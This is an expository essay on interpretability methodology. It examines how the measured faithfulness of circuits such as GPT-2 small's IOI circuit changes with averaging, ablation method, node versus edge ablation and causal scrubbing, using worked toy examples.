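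Most of these mistakes were small, though. Only 144 of the 1,354 lowered agreement by five percentage points or more. "Worse" here also means worse at reproducing answers. Answer agreement is a sensible standard, but it is only one metric, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it needn't rank circuits in the same order as a comparison of distributions.

### From many prompts to one number

Suppose a model has logit differences of 2 and 4 on two prompts, and a circuit has 6 and 0.

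| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Circuit | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Circuit divided by model | 300% | 0% | 150% |
| Absolute gap | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The circuit explains 3/3, or 100%, of performance if we average the scores before dividing, and 150% if we divide before averaging. Its score is off by 4 on both prompts, which is more than the model's average score of 3.

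The two percentages differ because they weight the prompts differently. Write $m_i$ for the model's score on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ for the circuit's. Then

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j} \cdot \frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

The ratio of averages is an average of the per-prompt ratios, with each prompt weighted by the model's score on it. Here prompt 1 gets a weight of 1/3 and prompt 2 gets 2/3, so the ratio of averages is 100%. The mean of ratios weights both prompts equally.

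Neither the ratio of averages nor the mean of the per-prompt ratios is always higher. Suppose the model scores +1 on 51 prompts and −1 on 49, and the circuit scores +1 on all of them. The averages are 0.02 for the model and 1 for the circuit, so the ratio of averages is 5,000%, while the mean of the ratios is 2%. I doubt anyone would guess from either figure that the circuit picks a different answer from the model on 49 of the 100 prompts.

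For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure than the published method, which averages first. By the weighting formula, the circuit therefore tends to recover a larger share of the logit difference on prompts where the model's own logit difference is small. Those prompts also produce the scores of tens of thousands of percent, which can distort a mean of ratios. A single score of 30,000% among a thousand prompts raises the mean by about 30 percentage points.

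Scores vary a lot even among typical prompts. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the scores, reached about 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance, since otherwise researchers may have selected it partly because its very high and very low scores average out. They recommend looking at the worst case as well as the average.

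### Cancellation

Balancing of this kind can make a wrong explanation look right. The published IOI measure takes the average gap between model and circuit and then its absolute value, so overshoots cancel undershoots. If we take absolute values first, nothing cancels, and the result can only be the same or larger:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[m - c]\,\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|m - c|\,\big]$$

In the two-prompt example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4. A later review of the IOI work reported, without giving a figure, that the circuit does not do well on the right-hand measure, and judged that it was probably overfitted to the mean logit difference. The reviewer still considered the mean logit difference the correct metric for the task, for reasons given below.

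Causal scrubbing has the same weakness when researchers look only at the average loss. One group tested the method on small artificial programs whose true computation they knew, and built two examples of this weakness.

In the first, the inputs are the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, equally common, and the correct output is 1 when the bits differ. The program returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, which makes the output random. A random output is also wrong half the time, so the average loss doesn't change and the test doesn't reject the hypothesis.

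That program is no better than guessing, so the group built a second one that is. Its input is a list of digits followed by either +1 or −1, and its job is to add everything up. It does so, but always adds 2 too many. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces the last number with one from another random input:

| Last number | Replacement | How often | Error after scrubbing |
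|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | same value | 50% | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. But the scrubbing changed the program's output on half the inputs. Looking at individual inputs would have exposed the problem, and the group reported that researchers at Redwood had started doing this.

A wrong hypothesis can make up for damage on some inputs by lowering the loss on others, but only if the model's loss isn't already zero everywhere. Logit difference has no upper limit, so the same cancellation can happen even when the model makes no mistakes. GPT-2 small rarely picks the wrong name on IOI prompts, but a circuit can still produce a larger logit difference than the full model on any of them.

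### Matching the performance or matching the outputs

*Causal scrubbing* argues for using the expected loss rather than comparing outputs input by input, because part of a model's behaviour may be noise and an explanation of the full behaviour would have to explain the noise too. Its extreme case is a randomly initialised model, which does nothing interesting but still produces definite outputs that an explanation would have to match.

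They also describe a more realistic case, in which one neuron stores two unrelated quantities that sometimes interfere with each other. Their hypothesis explains how the neuron represents each quantity but leaves the interference as unexplained error. Scrubbing then replaces the interference on each input with interference from other inputs, so the errors occur on different inputs but the average loss stays about the same. They count this as a success, provided the interference has no structure. If the model were compensating for the interference, the hypothesis would have to include that.

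One researcher defended the choice by arguing that the explanation is meant to help someone judge whether a model will keep performing well on new data, which requires understanding why it performs well now. Random interference doesn't help with that, but a KL divergence would penalise an explanation for leaving it out.

A critic of the method replied with an example. Suppose a network has learned $\sin(x)$, and researchers evaluate it on odd data where every correct answer is 0. Its mean squared error over a full cycle is 1/2. Now suppose that a hypothesis turns the scrubbed network's output into $\cos(x)$. The error is again 1/2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance, even though it describes a completely different function. Comparing the outputs directly gives

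$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\sin x - \cos x)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\sin x \cos x] = 1$$

which is twice the error that either function has against the labels.

The defenders answered that the metric should fit the question. A researcher who wants to know why the network resembles a sine should measure its distance from a sine. The metric in the example tests explanations of why the network performs as well as it does on data full of zeros, and a cosine performs equally well on that data. The critic objected that with a real network nobody knows in advance that it computes a sine, and proposed favouring hypotheses that give both a low loss and similar outputs.

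*Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines performance as the expected loss against the full model's predictions, so being right where the full model is wrong doesn't improve an ablated model's score.

The argument about noise holds only if the unexplained part is noise, and for IOI there is now evidence that much of it isn't. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model errors it was missing, and added 63 combinations of head and position to the published circuit. On a new set with 225 model errors, the expanded circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

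They then traced where the 137 newly reproduced errors came from and found that one influence was the object in the sentence. They changed "gave a bone to" into "gave a snack to", for example, and fed the added heads' information about the new object into the extended circuit. That switched the answer back to the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. The object evidently affects which name GPT-2 small chooses, even though it shouldn't matter to who receives it. This is one case study of one circuit, and it leaves the other 30 errors unexplained. Still, an average that treats such errors as noise would hide a real part of how the model chooses a name. That may be acceptable for explaining why the model usually succeeds, but it's a serious omission for anyone trying to understand its failures.

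Matching outputs has a limit of its own, which the defenders of expected loss also pointed out. Suppose that a model computes

$$f(x) = \sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$$

with three separate components. A circuit that contains just one of the positive components gives exactly the right output on every input, so it is perfect on every metric in this section, however researchers average it. It also misses two of the three components, including one that works against the others, much as the Negative Name Movers do in the IOI circuit.

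## How the replacement activations change the figure

The same circuit can score very differently depending on whether researchers replace the activations outside it with zeros, averages or activations from other prompts. Researchers don't agree on which to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses averages, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* uses activations from a randomly chosen prompt with a different answer and calls this standard procedure. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave the choice implicit.

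### What each replacement removes

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on a prompt $x$ into two pieces:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over the reference distribution, and $\delta(x)$ is the difference between its output on prompt $x$ and that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation keeps $\mu$ but replaces $\delta(x)$ with the $\delta$ from another prompt. The table also includes a method that adds random noise and optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces performance the least.

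| Replacement | Removes | Leaves | Distance from usual activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | everything, including the average | nothing | can be large, since the part may never output zero |
| Added noise | some of the information, depending on the strength of the noise | a blurred copy of the original | large if the noise is strong |
| Mean | whatever varies across the reference prompts | whatever those prompts share | can be large, since no prompt need produce the average |
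| Resample | whatever differs between the two prompts | whatever they share, plus details of the other prompt | none for one part alone, but parts can contradict each other |
| Optimal constant | whatever varies across the task's prompts | whatever constant helps most on the task | unrestricted |

Zero ablation can raise a circuit's score, even though it seems like the strictest test because the circuit gets no help from the parts outside it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how to adapt models to low-resource languages, kept selected attention heads of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and set the others to zero. On several languages, a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" kept more of the model's accuracy than the proposed circuit did. Yet removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed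 some that interfere with the answer.

*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because the averages it could feasibly compute often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs those heads when the alternative is losing them completely.

Adding noise differs from the other replacements because it doesn't remove the original activation. Researchers usually add it to the embeddings of certain words, so it also disturbs the inputs of the parts they want to keep. In 2024, Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 XL with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, with a standard deviation three times the embeddings' usual one. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3%. When they instead replaced the name's embeddings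 with a fitted constant, it fell to 8.7%, which is consistent with the noise leaving some information intact.

Mean ablation removes more, but the average itself can be an unusual input for the rest of the model. An example from the work on causal scrubbing is a model that predicts numbers and gives larger answers when one of its parts is set to its average. Even if that part is irrelevant to the prompts being tested, mean ablation will raise every answer. The model will then look worse on prompts where it usually guesses too high, and better on prompts where it usually guesses too low.

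Resample ablation avoids this problem because every replacement is an activation the model produces, but the replacement carries information about the wrong prompt. Li and Janson therefore distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the current prompt, from spoofing, the harm caused by false information. Spoofing can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or leave it with a contradictory mixture of information that never occurred in training. A drop in the explained fraction combines both kinds of harm.

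### Why the mean and resampling disagree

A toy function shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a model outputs $x \cdot y^2$. The circuit computes $x$, and a part outside the circuit supplies $y$, which is $+1$ on half the prompts and $-1$ on the other half. Since $y^2$ is always 1, the intact model outputs $x$.

The average of $y$ is 0, so mean ablation turns the output into $x \cdot 0^2 = 0$, and the circuit explains 0% of performance. Resampling replaces $y$ with its value from another prompt, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. The square is still 1, so the output is still $x$ and the circuit explains 100% of performance.

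Resampling $y$ does no harm because only its sign varies, and the model doesn't use the sign. But the model does need $y$ to have its usual size, which mean ablation removes.

An example from the work on causal scrubbing goes the other way. It involves dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. A hypothetical model has three modules and normally uses the first two. If dropout switches off the second, the model uses the third instead and does almost as well. Suppose the second module's average output is zero. Mean ablation then has the same effect on the rest of the model as dropout, so the third module takes over and the second appears to do nothing. Resampling gives the model an active but wrong signal from the second module, and performance drops.

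Suppose the right answer is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the second and third modules both output it. The model copies the second module's output unless that output is 0, in which case it copies the third module's. It scores 1 for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. If a circuit contains the third module but not the second, mean ablation sets the second module's output to its mean of 0, so the circuit copies the third module and is always right. With resampling, the circuit is right only half the time, so its average score is 0.

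| Toy model | Zero or mean ablation | Resample ablation | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \cdot y^2$, with $y$ outside the circuit | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Backup module, with the main module outside the circuit | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The second row is more worrying for anyone who relies on mean ablation, because a circuit without the main module gets a full score even though the intact model always uses that module.

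The inventors concede that their example is somewhat unrealistic, but GPT-2 small has something like it in its Backup Name Movers, which take over when the Name Movers are disabled. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for such backup heads on the IOI task, and first ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. It scored the ranking by the chance that a backup head comes above a head that isn't one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with the mean. The paper's own method accounts for what else has been ablated and scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all the replacements tested, so a better experiment can evidently make the choice of replacement matter much less.

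Both toy models depend on a nonlinearity. Write $f(x, y)$ for the score when the circuit's activations come from prompt $x$ and the rest take the value $y$. Mean ablation measures

$$f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$$

and resampling, averaged over many draws, measures

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$$

These are equal if the score depends linearly on $y$. So when the two methods give a circuit different average logit differences, and the averages use the same prompts, the logit difference must depend nonlinearly on the activations outside the circuit.

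Metrics that penalise errors on individual prompts separate the methods even in a linear model. If the output is $x + y$, freezing $y$ at its mean gives an average squared error of $\text{Var}(y)$. Replacing it with an independent draw $y'$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - y')^2] = 2\,\text{Var}(y)$$

which is twice as much. Some of the penalty for resampling is simply the cost of adding random variation.

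### The IOI circuit under different averages

Miller and colleagues reran the IOI test in 2024 with activations from single ABC prompts instead of averages, and the circuit's score went down. The drop was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads, but not when they ablated the connections between heads.

They also found that the score under mean ablation rises steadily with the number of ABC prompts in each average. The two results are consistent, because an average over one prompt is just a resampled activation, and adding prompts moves the replacement towards the true mean. If the prompts are independent, the standard deviation of an average of $n$ activations is $1/\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single activation. That ratio is 38% for the seven or so examples per template used for the 87% figure, and would be 10% for 100 examples.

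So "mean ablation" in the original experiment was still partly resampling, and averaging over more prompts would have given a figure above 87%. This is probably because a noisy average still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a smooth one only removes the information about the right ones. The small sample may have been an accident, since the public code divides the requested number of prompts among the 15 templates and the researchers may have used similar code for their experiments.

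The result depends on which prompts are averaged as well as how many. An early version of the IOI study averaged over IOI sentences rather than ABC sentences, so the averages still contained the information that a name was repeated. Ablating the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, which are supposed to detect the repetition, therefore seemed to have little effect. Wang and colleagues changed the reference distribution for this reason.

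If the average activations substituted outside the circuit still contain part of the answer, they inflate the explained fraction, because a circuit can leave out the heads that compute that part and lose hardly any performance.

The term "mean ablation" still covers very different experiments. Wang and colleagues averaged activations separately for each template and position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* averaged over 96 IOI prompts and pooled all the positions, so its averages don't show where in the sentence a head was active. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which most weights are zero, then froze everything outside each circuit at its average over the Python code used for training.

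Replacing activations with their average over ordinary Python code is a much harsher test of a circuit than replacing them with an average over sentences from one template. For example, one task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit also has to detect that the model is in the middle of a string, because an average over ordinary Python code doesn't contain that information, whereas an average over prompts that all break off inside a string would.

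### The sports-players circuit

The largest drop that Miller and colleagues report is for a circuit that recalls facts. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. A typical prompt states that Tiger Woods plays golf and then asks for the sport of Phil Simms, a football player. The score is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right sport first among football, baseball and basketball.

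With resample ablation, the circuit got 0% of the answers right. With mean ablation it did far better.

The two methods have different floors. Mean ablation replaces activations with averages over players of all three sports. If researchers ablate the whole model this way, it retains no information about the individual player, so it makes the same choice every time. If each sport is the right answer equally often, that choice is correct on a third of the prompts, and Miller and colleagues measured roughly 33%.

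In Miller and colleagues' resampling test, the fully ablated model scores 0% because of how they paired the prompts. The replacement activations always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, such as the baseball player Babe Ruth in place of Phil Simms. The model then outputs "baseball", which is wrong for Simms, and the same happens on every other prompt. If they had drawn replacement players at random, about a third would have shared the original player's sport, and the floor would have been near 33% again.

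The circuit also scored 0%, which means its information about Phil Simms never outweighed the information about Babe Ruth from the rest of the model. Under mean ablation, it had no competing answer to outweigh, so that test measures whether the circuit's signal is enough to produce the answer when the rest of the model is neutral. Requiring the circuit to prevail over a competing answer is a demanding test for a small circuit.

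Miller and colleagues don't think the 0% refutes the original work, because Nanda and colleagues were trying to find where the model looks up the fact and didn't claim to have found the full circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed with both kinds of replacement activations. This supports the original claim about where the lookup happens, though a reader who saw only the 0% would probably conclude the opposite.

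### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson argue that a fair test should count deletion and keep spoofing to a minimum. They ask how well the model could have done without a part, and answer by replacing its activation with the best possible constant:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

$M(x; a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with the part frozen at $a$, and $L$ measures how far that output is from the intact model's. For the IOI task, $L$ is KL divergence. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so the search for it starts from the average activation and adjusts it by gradient descent.

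They prove that no other replacement does less damage, as long as the replacement carries no information about the prompt. The proof is short. Write $g(a)$ for the average damage when the part is frozen at $a$. Zero and mean ablation each pick one value of $a$, so they can't do better than the minimum. Resampling picks $a$ at random, independently of the prompt, so its damage is an average of $g$ over many values, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

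$$\mathbb{E}_a[g(a)] \ge \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

Replacing an activation with the constant $a^*$ removes just as much information as zero, mean or resample ablation, so any further damage from those methods isn't due to missing information. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage to spoofing.

The extra damage turned out to be large. They ablated the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task. For the median part, zero ablation did about 9 times as much damage as the optimal constant, resampling 5.6 times and the mean 3 times. The one method that came close was counterfactual ablation, at 1.1 times. It takes the activation from a copy of the same sentence with other names, so most of the words still match. (The proof doesn't cover this method, because the replacement depends on the prompt.)

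A separate search under each replacement method looked for the best whole circuit with at most 1,000 edges. The best circuit under optal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. The replacement therefore affects how much of the model's behaviour a small circuit seems able to explain. The figures don't show how one circuit's score would change, because the circuits are different.

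Li and Janson also compared these results with the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the hand-found one. Under the other methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with a divergence 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favor of optimal ablation because they think careful manual work has probably found the important parts. That is reasonable but somewhat circular, since researchers use explained fractions to check whether the manual work was right.

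A more serious problem is that $a^*$ is fitted to the task. The proof guarantees that the constant carries no information about how one prompt differs from another, but it can still carry a great deal about what all the prompts have in common. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the best constant for a Duplicate Token head may well be one that signals to later heads that a name has occurred twice. Wang and colleagues stopped averaging over IOI sentences because the average leaked this information. An optimal ablation score is best read as the most favorable score that any method hiding the individual prompt can give.

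It is also less convenient, because the best constants depend on which parts are in the circuit, and a search over thousands of candidate circuits can't fit new constants for each one. Li and Janson therefore needed a search method that adjusts the circuit and the constants together.

### A model with a known answer

Nobody can check which replacement activations lead to the true circuit in GPT-2, because nobody knows that circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used models compiled from a written program rather than trained, in which every part has a known purpose.

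One of these, X-Proportion, reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and it doesn't use the first head or the second MLP. That leaves four nodes: the input, the first MLP, the second head and the output.

The question is whether the edge from the input to the second head belongs in the circuit. The head uses this edge only to get the position of each character. It presumably needs these positions to identify which characters come before the current one.

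The edge is essential under zero ablation, because replacing its contents with zeros erases the positions and the model fails. Resample ablation instead uses the edge's contents from another string. The characters differ, but the third character is still in third place, so the positions are unchanged and the model works perfectly. Whether the edge counts as part of the circuit therefore depends on the ablation method, even in a model that is fully understood.

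The choice of replacement activations had already caused confusion in 2023, when Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. They took the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, but all three methods used resampling or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead, and changed two of the methods to work with edges, all three scored perfectly.

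Mean ablation could give either result, depending on how the mean is computed. A mean computed separately at each position keeps the position information, while a mean pooled over all positions, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, destroys it.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts isn't enough to determine a best circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task". For X-Proportion, researchers have to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. For IOI, they have to decide how much the circuit should explain. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if it should explain why the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model picks.

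Some readers objected to the work online. One argued that there is a correct kind of ablation if researchers ask their question clearly enough. For example, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. A member of Miller's team replied that they had been trying to make the same point.

Another reader objected that mean ablation over ordinary web text should work as well as zero ablation for the first IOI question, because such text does not consistently call for a name. The team agreed that its wording was imprecise. The correction means that the choice of reference distribution often matters more than the choice between zero and an average. Gao and colleagues' averages over Python code are an example of this reader's approach.

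The two sides are close, but only starting from the question lets us call an ablation wrong. The early IOI averages were a mistake. The researchers wanted to know how the model detects a repeated name, but their replacement activations contained the information that a name was repeated. If the ablation defines the task, then every ablation is right for some task, and a strange result only means that the researchers studied a different one.

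A clear question determines what information to remove and what to leave, and so which reference prompts to use, but it leaves open whether to average the activations from those prompts or draw one at a time. For IOI, the two methods give different scores even when they use the same ABC prompts to answer the same question.

To settle this, one reader proposed that researchers really want the expected result over all possible replacements, $\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$, which both methods approximate with less computation. For an average logit difference, this favors resampling, because drawing one replacement for each of many prompts already estimates that expectation, while mean ablation estimates it correctly only if the model responds linearly. Miller's team replied that resampling biases the model towards a particular wrong output. Li and Janson would call that spoofing and say it shouldn't count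 against a circuit.

Defining the IOI task more precisely doesn't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether a circuit should still work when it receives false signals from the rest of the model. It probably doesn't need to if the aim is to find which parts carry the information, and mean or optimal ablation is the better choice for that. But a claim that the rest of the model is irrelevant does require it, because truly irrelevant parts could take their values from any other prompt without changing the answer.

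Some recent work doesn't rely on a single replacement method. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* evaluates each circuit together with a stated rule for replacing the activations outside it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and measures how their effect changes with the replacement, rather than assuming that one circuit is correct under every replacement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation to compare circuits across six tasks and five models, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and found that their conclusions held. Such a check takes little work, and running one on the sports-players circuit would have given readers an immediate reason for caution.

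## How the choice of parts to remove changes the figure

The 87% comes from an experiment that ablated attention heads. Researchers can also ablate single connections between parts, or whole routes from the prompt to the output, and they can ablate a part at only some words. For the IOI circuit, average scores have ranged from 22% to almost 150% across tests that differ in these choices.

### Nodes, edges and paths

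Take an invented model with three parts. A reads a number $x$ from the prompt and passes it on. B triples what it receives from A. C subtracts A's output from B's to get the answer:

$$3x - x = 2x$$

The number averages zero over the reference prompts, so mean ablation replaces A's output with 0.

Suppose a researcher claims that the circuit is the chain A → B → C, leaving out the direct edge from A to C. All three nodes are in the circuit, so node ablation has nothing to remove, and the circuit scores 100%. Node ablation keeps every edge between the remaining nodes, including any that the researcher left out.

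Edge ablation replaces only what one part receives from another. C now receives 0 in place of A's output, while B still receives the real $x$. The answer becomes $3x$, which is 150% of the intact model's output. If C added its two inputs instead of subtracting them, the intact model would produce $4x$ and the same chain would score 75%. Switching from node to edge ablation can therefore raise or lower the score.

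Edge ablation can let unclaimed information through too. Suppose B also reads a second number $y$ from the prompt, and sends its output both to C and straight to the model's output. The researcher claims that $x$ travels through A, B and C, and that $y$ goes from B straight to the output. Edge ablation keeps every edge on both routes because they are all in the circuit, so $x$ can also go from B straight to the output, a route the researcher claimed only for $y$.

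Path ablation closes this gap by computing B twice. The copy that feeds C gets the real $x$ and a replacement for $y$, and the copy that feeds the output gets the real $y$ and a replacement for $x$.

The trouble is the number of paths. A path through one layer of GPT-2 small can visit one of the twelve heads or none, and then the MLP or not, which makes 26 options. Over twelve layers that gives $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$ paths, even before anyone distinguishes between words in the prompt. Miller and colleagues left path ablation out of their experiments because it is so often impractical. (The names don't help here. What Wang and colleagues called "path patching" mostly changes one connection between two heads at a time, so it is closer to edge ablation.)

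### The IOI circuit with edges

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as heads and the connections between them, and they found it by testing connections. But they got the 87% using node ablation, which leaves all connections between the remaining heads intact. For example, their circuit connects the Previous Token heads to the Induction heads but not to the Name Movers, yet in the test the Name Movers could also receive the Previous Token heads' output.

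When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, at the word positions Wang and colleagues had stated, the average score was close to 150%. The ablated edges must on balance lower the logit difference, as the edge from A to C does in the toy model. Miller and colleagues find this score concerning because this test best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

Only part of the rise from 87% comes from the switch to edges. The later experiment also averaged over more ABC prompts (100) and computed a ratio for each prompt, and both changes raise the score. But even within that experiment, node ablation scored substantially lower than edge ablation.

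Automatic search methods can mix up nodes and edges in a similar way. Two of the methods that Conmy and colleagues tested in 2023 scored nodes, and the team converted these results to edges by including every edge between two important nodes. Miller and colleagues point out that two nodes can both matter while the edge between them doesn't, so this kind of search may be unable to rank edges correctly even if it ranks nodes well.

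### Token positions

A circuit can also specify the positions in the prompt where each part acts, as the IOI circuit does. A test that doesn't distinguish between positions either keeps a head's real output at all of them or replaces it at all of them.

For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found consistently lower scores when they ignored positions, whether they removed nodes or edges, even though ignoring positions keeps more of the model intact. The circuit's own heads seem to reduce the logit difference at some of the extra positions.

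### Removing the rest or restoring the circuit

The usual test starts from the original prompt and ablates the complement. A researcher can also start from a corrupted prompt, on which the model no longer gives the original answer, and paste in the circuit's activations from the original prompt. Together with the two tests that change the opposite set of parts, this makes four combinations:

| Prompt | Intervention | What should happen if the circuit is right |
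|---|---|---|
| Original | ablate the complement | performance stays |
| Original | ablate the circuit | performance disappears |
| Corrupted | restore the circuit | performance returns |
| Corrupted | restore the complement | performance stays low |

The first and third rows both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the answer. Restoring is the more lenient test, because the intact model computed the pasted activations with all of its connections in place.

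In the three-part model, suppose the researcher claims that only B matters, and C only outputs the answer. If we ablate A on the original prompt, B receives 0, triples it to 0, and the circuit scores 0%. If we instead run the model on a corrupted prompt with another number $x'$ and paste in B's output from the original prompt, the answer is $3x - x'$. This averages $3x$ over many corrupted prompts, for a score of 150%. B's stored output was computed using A, which the circuit leaves out.

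The direction also affects which parts researchers find when they test them one at a time. One of the researchers behind the docstring circuit, discussed below, explained this to a reader with two cases. If the model needs two heads to be right at the same time, restoring only one on a corrupted prompt has no effect, while corrupting only one on the original prompt clearly hurts performance. If either head is enough alone, restoring one clearly improves performance, while corrupting one has no effect. The researcher recommended checking both directions.

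### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing tests paths, and it can also test claims about what each part computes. The researcher writes a simplified program meant to explain the model and matches each step to a part of the model. The procedure then swaps activations in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

*Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a small model that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of those is true. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another part, C, don't matter.

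Suppose the test begins with the input (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true". It runs backwards from the output:

1. The output depends on D, which should represent "true" for this input. The procedure picks a random input on which D should also represent "true", such as (8, 0, 4), and will compute D as if for that input.
2. D reads A. For (8, 0, 4), A should represent "yes, above 3", so the procedure takes A's activation from another input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2).
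3. D also reads B. The second number in (8, 0, 4) is not above 3, so B's activation comes from another input of that kind, such as (1, 2, 8).
4. C doesn't matter according to the hypothesis, so its activation comes from any input at all.
5. A and B supposedly use only one number each, so whatever else they read also comes from random inputs.

The procedure then runs the rest of the model on this mixture and compares the output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7). It repeats this many times and averages the results. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do as well as before.

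In the test of the parenthesis classifier, a single output drew on up to 51 different strings. More detailed hypotheses score lower partly because each extra claim permits more swaps, so one run can mix more inputs. Two versions of the hypothesis that explained only some of the heads in detail recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, while the version with all the details recovered 72%.

Allowing fewer swaps can also raise the figure. The same researchers tested a simple account of which information reaches each input of the induction heads in a two-layer model. These heads continue repeated sequences. The account recovered 35%. They then loosened it, for example by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and it recovered 86%. The looser account may well be a better explanation, but it also permits fewer swaps. A hypothesis that everything matters permits none and scores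 100%.

The procedure can't detect that a researcher has mistaken one feature for another if the two always occur together in the data, because both permit exactly the same swaps. It is also hard to apply to quantities that vary continuously, because it swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly on a feature.

### Causal scrubbing on the IOI circuit

A researcher who helped find the IOI circuit later tested it with a simplified form of causal scrubbing. Paths in the circuit received the real prompt, and all other paths received a prompt from the same template with random names. This tested where the information flows but not what each head does with it.

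In the first experiment, information could pass through any MLP along the circuit's paths, as in the original work, but only heads in the circuit received real information. The test also treated each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value is what it copies. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points across prompts.

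The second experiment allowed only direct connections between heads inside the circuit. The rest of the model could still affect the inputs at certain entry points, such as the queries of the S-Inhibition heads. This left 22% of the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 64 percentage points.

| Test of the IOI circuit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Node ablation at stated positions (Wang and colleagues) | 87% |
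| Edge ablation at stated positions (Miller and colleagues) | close to 150% |
| Causal scrubbing, any MLP allowed on the circuit's paths | 50% |
| Causal scrubbing, only direct connections inside the circuit | 22% |

Both scrubbing experiments used 100 prompts, so the average scores have standard errors of about 6 percentage points, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two averages. But scores varied widely across prompts. If they were normally distributed, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name on about one prompt in five in the first experiment and more than one in three in the second. The author didn't know why the results were so noisy but suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model.

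The author gave two reasons for the gap between 87% and 50%. Resampling does more damage here than mean ablation, and causal scrubbing selects paths rather than nodes. In the node test, the Name Movers at the last word could read the correct output of the Induction heads at the second "John". Causal scrubbing blocks that connection because it isn't in the circuit.

The later experiments make me cautious about both reasons. When Miller and colleagues cut the unclaimed edges, the score rose instead of falling. Switching from averages to resampled activations made no statistically significant difference to their edge-level score. The damage may come from separating whole paths, which neither of their tests did, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the prompts that supplied the replacement activations.

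The author concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87% figure implied, but not bad enough to seriously undermine the paper's claims. The author thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths also matter and nobody has a short description of them.

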